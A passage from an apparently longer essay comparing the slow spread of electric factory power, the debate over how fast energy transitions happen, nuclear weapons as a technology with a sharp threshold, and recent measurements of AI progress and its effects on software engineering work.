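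Unit drive did not become the usual method until the 1920s, partly because of the cost of the motors. A shared motor only had to meet the average demand of its group, whereas individual motors each had to meet their own machine's peak, so unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. Toolmakers also had to adapt machines they had designed for belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their models for individual motors. Engineers were still debating group and unit drive in 1926.

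David attributed most of the delay to existing factories. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes his explanation that it was unprofitable to replace a plant that still worked, even if it was designed for steam power. The new approach also needed experienced factory architects and electrical engineers, who could gain that experience only by building many different kinds of plant. Electricity suppliers tried to help. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering work for free. Suppliers had the most success with companies that were putting up new buildings, since few owners wanted to write off equipment they had already paid for.

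### The productivity growth of the 1920s

Devine's figures for American manufacturing let readers compare the spread of motors with the growth of productivity. The last two columns show the change over the preceding ten years.

| Year | Electric share of power for machinery | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | +27% | −23% |
| 1899 | 5% | +15% | −10% |
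| 1909 | 25% | +14% | −15% |
| 1919 | 53% | +12% | −18% |
| 1929 | 78% | +72% | +52% |

Output per hour had grown by about 1.3% a year between 1889 and 1919. At that rate, the gain of the 1920s would have taken 42 years. Yet the electric share rose slightly less in the 1920s than in the decade before. Factories had changed how they used their motors, as unit drive and new buildings became common. The main inventions were more than thirty years old, but someone who saw only the productivity figures might have concluded that a major one had appeared around 1919. A jump in an economic statistic is therefore poor evidence that the technology behind it has just crossed a threshold.

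David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to labour and capital combined) grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Industries that had electrified more also tended to get more output from their capital.

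Other changes also helped raise productivity in American factories. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use labour more efficiently just as many of them were investing in new plants. David and Wright also credit the spread of Ford's assembly methods and a growing supply of high-school graduates who could learn new routines quickly. British factories electrified later but had caught up by the end of the 1930s. Annual productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% before 1914 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, a much smaller improvement than in the United States.

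Economic historians still disagree about how much electricity mattered. In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) rebuilt the American estimates with more industries and better measures of workers' skills, and rejected the idea that growth spread from one dominant technology. The engineers' accounts are strong evidence that unit drive changed factories, but they cannot establish how much of the 72% was due to it.

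### The dispute over the speed of energy transitions

A factory owner could decide alone to electrify, but a country that changes its main fuel needs new mines, wells, pipelines, power stations, vehicles and heating systems. In 2016 the journal *Energy Research & Social Science* published an exchange about how long such changes take. Sovacool's *How long will it take?* opened the exchange by questioning the mainstream view that they take decades or centuries.

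The best-known proponent of that view is the geographer Vaclav Smil, who also took part in the exchange. He had argued in earlier work that every energy transition takes decades and that the largest systems take longest. Coal took 103 years to reach 5% of the energy used in the United States and another 26 to reach 25%. Worldwide, oil passed 25% only in 1953, about nine decades after Edwin Drake drilled his well in Pennsylvania. Smil thought it impossible to replace the world's fossil-fuel system even in five decades.

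By contrast, *The history and politics of energy transitions* (Sovacool, 2016) lists ten rapid transitions. For most of them, the duration given is the time a technology or fuel took to grow from 1% to 25% of its market.

| Place | Change | Years | People affected (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Flex-fuel cars | 1 | 2 |
| Kuwait | Oil | 2 | 0.28 |
| Indonesia | Gas stoves | 3 | 216 |
| Denmark | Combined heat and power | 3 | 5.1 |
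| Sweden | Efficient electronics for office lighting | 7 | 2.3 |
| China | Improved cookstoves | 8 | 592 |
| Netherlands | Natural gas | 10 | 11.5 |
| France | Nuclear electricity | 11 | 72.8 |
| Ontario | Coal power, from 25% to zero | 11 | 13 |
| United States | Air conditioning | 16 | 52.8 |

The list mixes very different changes, from Indonesian families swapping one stove for another to France building a fleet of nuclear power stations. The measurement also seems loose, since Sovacool dates the French transition to 1974–1982, which is eight years, but gives its length as eleven.

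*Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* (Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, 2016) replies that the fast and slow cases measure different things. Energy historians usually describe a transition with a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. On this curve, the ratio of the new technology's share to everything else's grows by the same percentage each year. The ratio must grow 33-fold to take the share from 1% (a ratio of 1 to 99) to 25% (1 to 3), and 99-fold to take it from 1% to 50% (1 to 1). Going from 10% to 90% takes 81-fold growth, which needs almost as long as going from 1% to 50%.

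Because earlier historians used 50% as the end point of a transition, Grubler and colleagues say that Sovacool's durations need doubling. Doubling is too much, because on their own curve 99-fold growth takes only about 1.3 times as long as 33-fold growth. For his fast cases, excluding Kuwait and Brazil, doubling gives a range of 6 to 32 years and the curve gives about 4 to 21. Both ranges are well below the 47 to 69 years that Grubler and colleagues cite for transitions in western European economies during the twentieth century, so the choice of end point explains only a small part of the disagreement.

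Their stronger objection concerns what Sovacool counted. When American regulators required catalytic converters, nearly every new car had one within a year, but cars with converters took ten years to go from 10% to 90% of the cars on the road. New sales are a flow into the stock of cars on the road, which changes only as people scrap old cars.

### Four ways to time one transition

Brazil's flex-fuel cars, which run on petrol, ethanol or any mixture of the two, show how much these choices matter.

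| What to count | Result |
|---|---|
| New car sales, from 1% to 25% | 1 year |
| New car sales, up to 90% | 5 years, 2004–2009 |
| All registered cars | 40% after 6 years |
| Energy for road transport | 18% from the cars' ethanol after 6 years |

The last figure is so low partly because drivers could buy a flex-fuel car and keep filling it with petrol. The starting date is also debatable. Brazil had launched its national ethanol programme in 1975, and cars that ran only on ethanol dominated sales for a while in the 1980s, until fuel shortages put buyers off. By 2004 the country already had ethanol plants, pumps and drivers who knew the fuel. Brazil's transition is the fastest case on Sovacool's list when measured by sales from 2004, but it was still incomplete 35 years after the national programme began.

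Smil's long durations also depend on the starting date. Coal passed 25% of world energy in 1871, more than 500 years after the first commercial mines opened in England, but for most of that time hardly anyone outside a few places was trying to use it. Counting those centuries makes the later change look slower than it was, but starting at 1%, as Sovacool does, leaves out the preparation that made the change possible. Grubler and colleagues cite a study of 16 energy technologies in which this early period of trial and adjustment lasted 22 years on average, ending when 2.5% of potential users had adopted the technology.

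Sovacool largely accepts that the answer depends on what people count, and he adds that a sweeping transition may be a bundle of smaller substitutions. That seems the best reading of the exchange. Smil describes the whole bundle, while most of Sovacool's cases are single substitutions within it.

### What made the fast cases fast

Most of the fast changes left the surrounding system in place. Denmark could adopt combined heat and power quickly because many towns already had pipes carrying hot water from oil-fired plants. Grubler and colleagues find a similar pattern in transport. In the United States, diesel and electric locomotives took 12 years to go from doing 10% of the work that steam engines had done to doing 90%, since they ran on the same tracks. By the same measure, building the railway network had taken 54 years, and the growth of all transport networks together took 80. In the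 Soviet Union, which had a completely different economic system, the change of locomotives took 13 years and the growth of all transport networks also took 80.

Fast adopters had often started late, after others had done the early work. Latecomers can buy a tested product and have less old equipment to protect. Britain, which pioneered coal, gave it up more slowly than southern European countries that had adopted it later and less completely.

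Governments also promoted these changes heavily. Indonesia gave households a free stove and gas cylinder while cutting its kerosene subsidy, and the number of gas stoves rose from 3 million to 43 million between 2007 and 2009. Sweden bought almost 30,000 of the new lighting units itself before promoting them to everyone else. China's programme raised improved stoves from under 1% of the market in 1982 to over 80% in 1998, and relied on rural people to build and maintain them. In most cases users also got an obvious benefit, such as a less smoky kitchen or a cooler house.

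Crises made some of these changes more urgent. Sovacool names the Second World War as a cause in France and Kuwait, and the oil shocks of the 1970s in Denmark and Brazil. War also seems to have shortened the trial period for jet aircraft and nuclear power, because military buyers cared little about price and companies shared their inventions.

### Solar power and electric cars in China

Solar panels supplied about 1% of the world's electricity in 2015, about 7% in 2024 and more than 8% in 2025. If the share keeps following a logistic curve, it would take around 20 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. This is much faster than the twentieth-century transitions in western Europe, and faster than specialists expected. In 2010 the energy researcher Peter Lund estimated that solar could reach 15% of world electricity by 2050 at the earliest. At its recent rate of growth, it would get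 there by about 2030.

But electricity makes up only about a fifth of the energy people finally use, so solar power still supplied less than 2% of the total in 2025. So far, it has mostly added to other sources rather than replaced them. The world burned more coal in 2024 than in any earlier year, much as British shipowners kept adding sailing ships while steam gained ground. The transition could also be dated from 1954, when Bell Labs demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell. For decades after that, panels were used on satellites, on remote buildings and in subsidised markets, above all in Germany, before Chinese factories made them cheap enough to compete widely.

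China's switch to electric cars looks faster in sales than in the number of vehicles on the road. Battery cars and plug-in hybrids made up about 5% of new cars in 2020, nearly half in 2024 and more than half in 2025. But they made up less than 2% of all vehicles on Chinese roads at the end of 2020 and about 12% at the end of 2025. That growth corresponds to taking roughly 11 years to go from 10% to 90% of vehicles, close to the 12 years Grubler and colleagues give for early cars replacing horses in the United States about a century ago.

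Both technologies had the advantages of the earlier fast cases, including a good fit with existing wiring and roads. China also subsidised buyers for more than a decade, and its largest cities made number plates for petrol cars scarce or expensive. These cases are little evidence that transitions in general have become faster. Products that fit into an existing system have always been able to spread quickly, and solar power turned out to be a better example of such a product than most forecasters expected.

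### What carries over to AI

David's comparison has already been tested once, in the late 1990s, when American productivity growth picked up several years after he had argued that computers needed time. Yet David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, describes how the personal computer spread through offices without changing much about how they worked. People produced more and better-looking documents. Companies had started with whatever was easiest to fit into the existing organisation, just as mill owners had first replaced the engine in the basement.

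Narayanan and Kapoor use the history of electricity to argue that AI will also take decades to have its full effect. But AI has one large advantage over the electric motor, which is that people can try it without rebuilding their workplaces. They need little more than a computer and a connection, because the heavy equipment, including the data centres and their electricity supply, is elsewhere. For a person working alone, AI is like a new locomotive on existing tracks, and there is no reason its use should take decades to spread.

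Reorganising work is harder. Suppose an insurer takes twenty days to settle a claim. Its staff spend two hours on each file, mostly writing letters, and the rest of the time the file waits for documents, an assessor's visit or a manager's signature. AI that writes the letters in seconds saves most of the two hours, but the customer still waits about twenty days. To settle simple claims on the same day, the insurer would have to let software approve them, decide who answers for its mistakes, and find other work for the staff who passed files along. Until it does, AI will save staff time without settling claims much faster, a limited gain like the factory's smaller coal bill.

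As a measure of AI's spread, the number of people with access to a model is more like Brazil's car sales than its fuel use. It rises quickly but shows little about how much work has changed. The share of claims that an insurer settles in the new way would be a better measure, and it would probably rise much later.

None of this guarantees a surge in productivity. David and Wright warn that the electric precedent can show only that it is too early to be disappointed, since a technology's later course depends on choices people have yet to make. With electricity, manufacturers had to wait for enough architects and engineers to learn how to design factories that made the best use of electric motors. AI may be able to do much of the equivalent planning itself, which could shorten the wait by relieving the shortage of expertise that David described. The insurer's managers would still have to agree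 to the plan, though, and for some of them that would mean agreeing to abolish their own departments.

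## Nuclear weapons, a technology with a real threshold

The atomic bomb changed warfare without thousands of owners and managers first having to reorganise their work around it. Two German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and less than seven years later the United States used it to destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Christiano considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his rule that technology improves gradually, so they are a good case for examining what a threshold is and how much it explains.

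### How a chain reaction takes off

A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split, which releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these neutrons split other nuclei, while the rest escape or are absorbed by impurities. Physicists describe this balance with the multiplication factor, k, which is the number of fissions in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation.

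Raising k by about 2%, from 0.99 to 1.01, turns a shrinking reaction into a growing one. Suppose a reaction starts with 1,000 fissions. After 100 generations, there are about 370 fissions per generation if k is 0.99, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37, and about 2,700 if k is 1.01. After 1,000 generations, the reaction has died out at 0.99 and reached 21 million fissions per generation at 1.01.

Nothing else about the materials has to change suddenly at that point. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official 1945 account, describes how k rose as suppliers delivered purer uranium. Commercial uranium oxide gave a value of about 0.87 at the end of 1941. A cleaner grade gave 0.98 in May 1942, and oxide purified with ether gave 1.007 in July. These values were for a reactor of infinite size. A real reactor loses neutrons through its surface, so it also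 has to be big enough to sustain a chain reaction.

Enrico Fermi's group built its reactor from layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Below the threshold, a steady supply of stray neutrons produces a reaction that settles at a level proportional to 1/(1 − k). The level is 10 times the supply when k is 0.9, 100 times at 0.99 and 1,000 times at 0.999. By measuring this rise as layers were added, Fermi could predict almost to the exact brick when the reaction would sustain itself, according to *The First Pile* (Allardice and Trapnell, 1946). On 2 December 1942, a colleague drew out the last control rod in steps. After each step the neutron count climbed and levelled off, until at 3.25 in the afternoon it kept climbing, and Fermi let the reaction run for 28 minutes.

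The reactor produced about half a watt. Its k was at most 1.0006, and about 1% of the neutrons from fission emerge late, some by as much as a minute. Smyth reports that with a control rod just past the critical position, the reaction took about four hours to double. In a bomb, the chain reaction has to grow on the immediate neutrons alone, and each generation takes about ten billionths of a second. If every fission caused two more, 80 generations would split nearly half a kilogram of uranium in under a millionth of a second, releasing about half the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. So the speed of change beyond a threshold depends on how far past it the process gets and how long each generation takes, and the same would be true of AI that does AI research.

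### From the reactor to the bomb

Physicists had explained fission by January 1939, and that spring groups in New York showed that it released extra neutrons. Physicists first sustained a chain reaction at the end of 1942 and tested a bomb 31 months later, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The bombs dropped that August had yields of 15,000 and 21,000 tons of TNT, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2026).

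Much of the work after 1942 went into producing fissile material, which can sustain the fast reaction a bomb needs. The two kinds are uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and plutonium, which reactors make from the rest of the uranium. Before Fermi had shown that a reactor would work, the government was already negotiating with the chemical company DuPont over a plutonium plant that would cost $350 million. Factories and fissile material took about 90% of the money spent on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme.

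### How unusual the jump was

To find out how often technologies jump, AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt advances and found usable data for 38 trends. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a jump as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years that actually passed. A record that had been rising by 2 a year and then gained 200 in five years would count as a jump of 95 years.

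AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, counts 63 events in which some trend jumped ahead by at least ten years. In ten of them, the jump exceeded a century and the researchers judged that it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years (approx.) | Times the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,500 | 5 |
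| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | 6,800 | 2,400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,100 | 32 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,300 | 78 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 | 35 |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | 400 | 6 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 350 | 4 |
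| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 230 | 2.5 |
| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 | 2.7 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | 130 | 1.9 |

The pyramid ranks first because the trend before it was so slow. The tallest structures grew only from 5 to 13 metres between about 10,000 and 4000 BC, though that trend rests on only three data points. Explosives had also improved slowly. Between about AD 800 and 1942, the best went from half as powerful as TNT by weight to nearly twice as powerful. The Nagasaki bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. No other jump in the table multiplied the previous record by as much as a hundred.

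Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one of these large, clear jumps. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain one, so they treat 32% as a loose upper bound on how often technologies jump in general. In a reply under the post *A prior for technological discontinuities*, someone involved in the investigation adds that the suggested areas often contained many technologies, most of which may never have jumped, so the true rate is probably well below 32%. The result also depends on the curve a researcher expects. If ship size was growing hyperbolically, as naval records suggest, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend.

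Even so, Katja Grace, who led *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. She also found little connection between a jump and an invention's importance. The Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, was a military disappointment. Penicillin caused no jump in American deaths from syphilis. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped start the current AI boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, and computer chess improved very smoothly.

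Nuclear weapons look much less abrupt by other measures. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the cost of building one more early bomb at about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, and the average cost, including development, at about $111,000. TNT itself cost about $10,400 a ton. These figures are rough, and the one for TNT leaves out the bomb casing, but they show no sign of a sudden drop in cost. The atomic bomb let a single aircraft destroy a city, but large fleets could already do so. In March 1945 about 280 American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people, a toll comparable to Hiroshima's that August.

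### Why there were no feeble early versions

AI Impacts attributes the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, not directly to the chain reaction. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, estimates that nuclear sources typically hold about a hundred thousand times as much energy by weight as chemical ones. But a large gap doesn't guarantee a large first step, since early jet-powered cars were only slightly faster than the best cars with piston engines. Grace argues that nuclear weapons could not have started out similarly weak, because there is no nuclear explosion below a critical mass of fissile material. Even centuries of low-budget research would have produced nothing and then a very powerful bomb.

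A reader objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. A badly made bomb can blow itself apart before much of its material has reacted, and the American Davy Crockett, a small battlefield weapon, had a yield of about 10 tons of TNT. The objection is fair for total yield but weaker for power by weight, because the Davy Crockett's warhead weighed about 23 kilograms and so had the explosive power of several hundred times its weight in TNT. With that amendment, Grace's argument seems right. There were no nuclear explosions below the threshold because the chain reaction could not sustain itself, and bombs just above it were so powerful for their weight because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones.

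Christiano's case for gradual AI progress assumes that before anyone builds transformative AI, someone will build a slightly worse version. In the case of the atomic bomb, the slightly worse version was a pile of graphite and uranium that had no practical use.

### What stayed gradual

The United States had about ten bombs in 1946, 300 in 1950 and more than 31,000 at its peak in 1967. It was the only country with the bomb until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Its four-year monopoly gave it much less control over events than one might expect. During that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, partly because the United States could not have won a war against so large a country with a few dozen bombs.

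The weapons kept improving too. America's Castle Bravo test of 1954 had a yield equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb and three times what its designers expected, according to the World Economic Forum's *How today's nuclear weapons compare to those used in WWII* (2020). Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests. In *The rise and fall of nuclear weapons testing*, Olson (2026) counts 178 in 1962 alone, as both superpowers rushed to test designs before an expected ban.

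At first, countries relied on propeller-driven bombers to deliver nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in 1957. A weapon could then get from Moscow to New York in 24 minutes, down from about 14 hours. This was itself a jump, but Grace points out that people could have forecast it, because a missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all and rocket speeds had been rising more quickly than aircraft speeds for years. Missile submarines began patrols in 1960.

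Governments took even longer to work out what the weapons were for. The strategist Bernard Brodie argued in 1946 that the main purpose of armed forces would now be to prevent wars. In 1954 the United States threatened "massive retaliation" against even limited attacks, and during the 1960s it moved towards smaller, more credible responses. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. Coded locks to prevent unauthorised use of a weapon also date from the 1960s.

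So an observer in 1945 could have dated the invention exactly and still known very little about the nuclear age. The threshold determined when a bomb became possible, but how dangerous it would be depended on arrangements that people built over the next quarter-century.

### Following the fissile material

The first plan for international control failed. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority run all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union would not accept inspections while America kept its bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968 and took effect in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers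 promise to pursue disarmament.

Inspectors concentrate on fissile material because a bomb is impossible without it and it is very hard to make. Uranium-235 and ordinary uranium are chemically almost identical and differ in weight by about 1%, so separating them requires a specialised plant. Plutonium has to be made in a reactor and then extracted from intensely radioactive fuel in another plant. A bomb design is much easier to obtain. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they had a credible design within about three years.

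Nuclear inspection resembles auditing. A country declares its material, and inspectors weigh and sample it, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with the operators' records. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a first bomb. Thousands of hospitals and universities can use radioactive materials without inspectors treating each one as a possible weapons programme.

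This system has had serious failures. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s while inspectors checked the material it had declared, and the IAEA learned the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. A protocol adopted in 1997 gave inspectors wider access in the countries that accept it. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Smaller plants have also made enrichment easier to hide.

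President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but by 2025 only nine did. Alliances and the cost of a bomb partly explain this, but it also helped that bombs require scarce fissile material, which inspectors can track far more easily than an idea. Computing power is the nearest candidate for a similar point of control over AI.

### What makes a threshold decisive

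Four features of nuclear weapons together made their threshold decisive:

- The process sustains itself once it passes a definite point. Below a k of one, a reaction needs a constant supply of neutrons from outside, and above it the reaction grows by itself.
- There is a great deal to gain just beyond that point and very little just short of it, so weaker versions do not prepare society for the stronger one.
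- A few units can have a decisive effect. Two bombs destroyed two cities, and Japan surrendered within days, although historians disagree about how much the Soviet declaration of war on 8 August contributed.
- The effect does not depend on wide adoption. One government could build and use the bomb without customers, new habits or the consent of anyone it affected.

The list excludes the scarcity of fissile material because scarcity made the threshold easier to police but did not make it more real. It also excludes advance warning. Fermi had plenty of warning because he knew which quantity to measure and that its critical value was exactly one, but nobody has a comparable number for AI.

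Nuclear electricity shows how much the last two features matter. Power stations use the same chain reaction as the bomb and cross the same threshold every time they start up. But they have an effect only if utilities buy them, regulators license them, neighbours tolerate them and their power is cheap enough to sell. The first station to supply a public grid opened in the Soviet Union in 1954. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17% in the 1990s and has since fallen to about 9%. Evidence that AI research had become self-sustaining would therefore establish only the first feature. Whether the result was more like the bomb or the power station would depend on what the AI could do before anyone else had to adopt it.

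## Programming and mathematics, where AI has moved fastest

AI has improved fastest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer without human help. A programmer can run a program against tests, and a mathematician can write a proof in a language that a computer checks line by line. Companies use such checks to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in these two fields. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

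A correct proof settles a conjecture immediately, but after a program is written, someone still has to sell it, maintain it and take responsibility for its faults.

### How METR measures progress

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so the researchers fit a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, which they call its time horizon. A model with a five-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though the model usually needs much less time.

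The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached 4 hours and 50 minutes. A METR researcher explains this figure in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year. Between 2019 and 2025, horizons had doubled slightly less than twice a year.

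The trend is more certain than any single value. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could already do nearly everything in the test. METR (2026) noted that month that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. Adding longer tasks requires a lot of skilled work, since timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

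ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The people METR timed on the harder tasks may also have been more skilled than those it timed on the easier ones, which could distort the doubling time, and outsiders do not have the data to test this.

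Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought that was much too low. If the old and new tasks are comparable, the November figure suggests that her first forecast was about right.

A company cannot necessarily hand 27-hour jobs to a model with a 27-hour horizon. If the model were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, it would complete 90% of four-hour tasks but reach 99% only on tasks of about 23 minutes. METR's checkable tasks also leave out much of what skilled people do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

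### Why steady progress can feel like a jump

Coding agents are language models with tools that let them edit files, run programs and correct their mistakes. METR's measurements show no jump in late 2025, when many programmers began to feel that these agents had suddenly started to work. The measurements rose from one hour in March to 4 hours and 50 minutes in November. That is about 2.3 doublings, or one every four months or slightly less, which is close to the trend since then.

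Part of the explanation is that small errors compound. If a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

Suppose a programmer needs four hours to do such a task herself, or one hour to instruct an agent and check its work. If the agent fails, she has lost the hour and still has to do the task.

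| Reliability per step | Success on a 100-step task | Her average time if she delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2% | 4.9 hours |
| 98% | 13% | 4.5 hours |
| 99% | 37% | 3.5 hours |
| 99.5% | 61% | 2.6 hours |
| 99.9% | 90% | 1.4 hours |

At 98% reliability per step, she would try the agent, waste her time and go back to writing code by hand. If she tried again at 99.5%, it would save her more than a third of her working time, and she would reasonably say that everything had changed. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so they can succeed with lower reliability per step, but the mistakes they miss compound in the same way. AI can therefore reach a threshold where it becomes worth using, even if its capability rises smoothly.

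The time horizon can exaggerate a change as well. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, so a model that could do the shorter ones could soon do the longer ones. Going from 30 minutes to five hours was much harder than going from three minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

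### What happened to programmers' work

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. An Anthropic spokesperson told *Fortune* in January 2026 that AI wrote 70 to 90% of the company's code. Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, gave a figure of 65% that April.

These shares are a poor measure of how much more software people finish. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. With AI agents, the developers wrote eight times as many lines of code but published only 30% more releases. If AI had made coding eight times as fast and changed nothing else, a 30% gain would imply that coding had been about a quarter of developers' work. That is plausible, since earlier studies put the share between 9% and 61%.

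In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. METR began a second trial later that year. Developers who returned from the first were about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but both results were also consistent with no effect. The true gain was probably larger, because many developers declined to join or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the trial left out some of the work on which AI helped most.

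METR has since compared two models in a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, and gave them eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. But a computer could measure success on this task exactly, and nobody had to decide what to build or persuade a customer to accept it, which are both much larger parts of most software work.

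The quality of the code also limits the gains. Narayanan and Kapoor report that in one set of logs from volunteers, who may not be typical, only 44% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the saved version of a project. When people let the agent do everything and did not review the result, they introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of people working alone.

### Will AI replace software engineers?

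Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will not replace software engineers, however capable it becomes. They divide software work into three layers: deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering a tested product that someone is accountable for. AI has reduced the work in the second layer, but engineers still have to understand users' needs, negotiate priorities and take responsibility when something breaks. When AI takes over routine decisions, they argue, companies compete on harder ones. Cheaper code also increases demand for software, and so for engineers. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

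An examination of several layoffs that companies or the press had attributed to AI found other explanations. Block, a payments company that cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. New York State asks companies to say whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May, one company had said yes, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers affected.

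But Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that companies adopting AI usually slow their hiring instead of firing people, so a lack of layoffs is weak evidence. They cite a study by Federal Reserve economists, which found that the number of US software engineers was still growing, but that AI had slowed the growth by about three percentage points a year. Over three and a half years, that would leave employment about a tenth lower than it would otherwise have been. The study leaves out the self-employed, and AI's effect is hard to separate from a slowdown after the pandemic hiring boom.

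Young programmers seem to have lost the most. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to show that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022 to July 2025. Older developers did much better. Overall demand for engineers could still be healthy, but the decline makes the crane-operator picture less reassuring, because people usually learn to supervise code by first writing a lot of it.

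The argument also depends on capability more than Narayanan and Kapoor admit. They say the outer layers resist automation for reasons other than capability, but one of those reasons is that today's AI is too unreliable for a team to release important code it does not understand. Narayanan gave evidence of this unreliability in a July 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). Over about two years, models' accuracy rose sharply, while their reliability, which includes giving the same result every time and noticing when they have failed, improved by only five or ten percentage points. If reliability caught up, teams would keep a human in charge only because law, custom or customers required it. Narayanan and Kapoor think society can and should insist on human control. They may be right, but a company that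 dropped the requirement would save money, and they acknowledge that nobody has good data on how often companies already do so.

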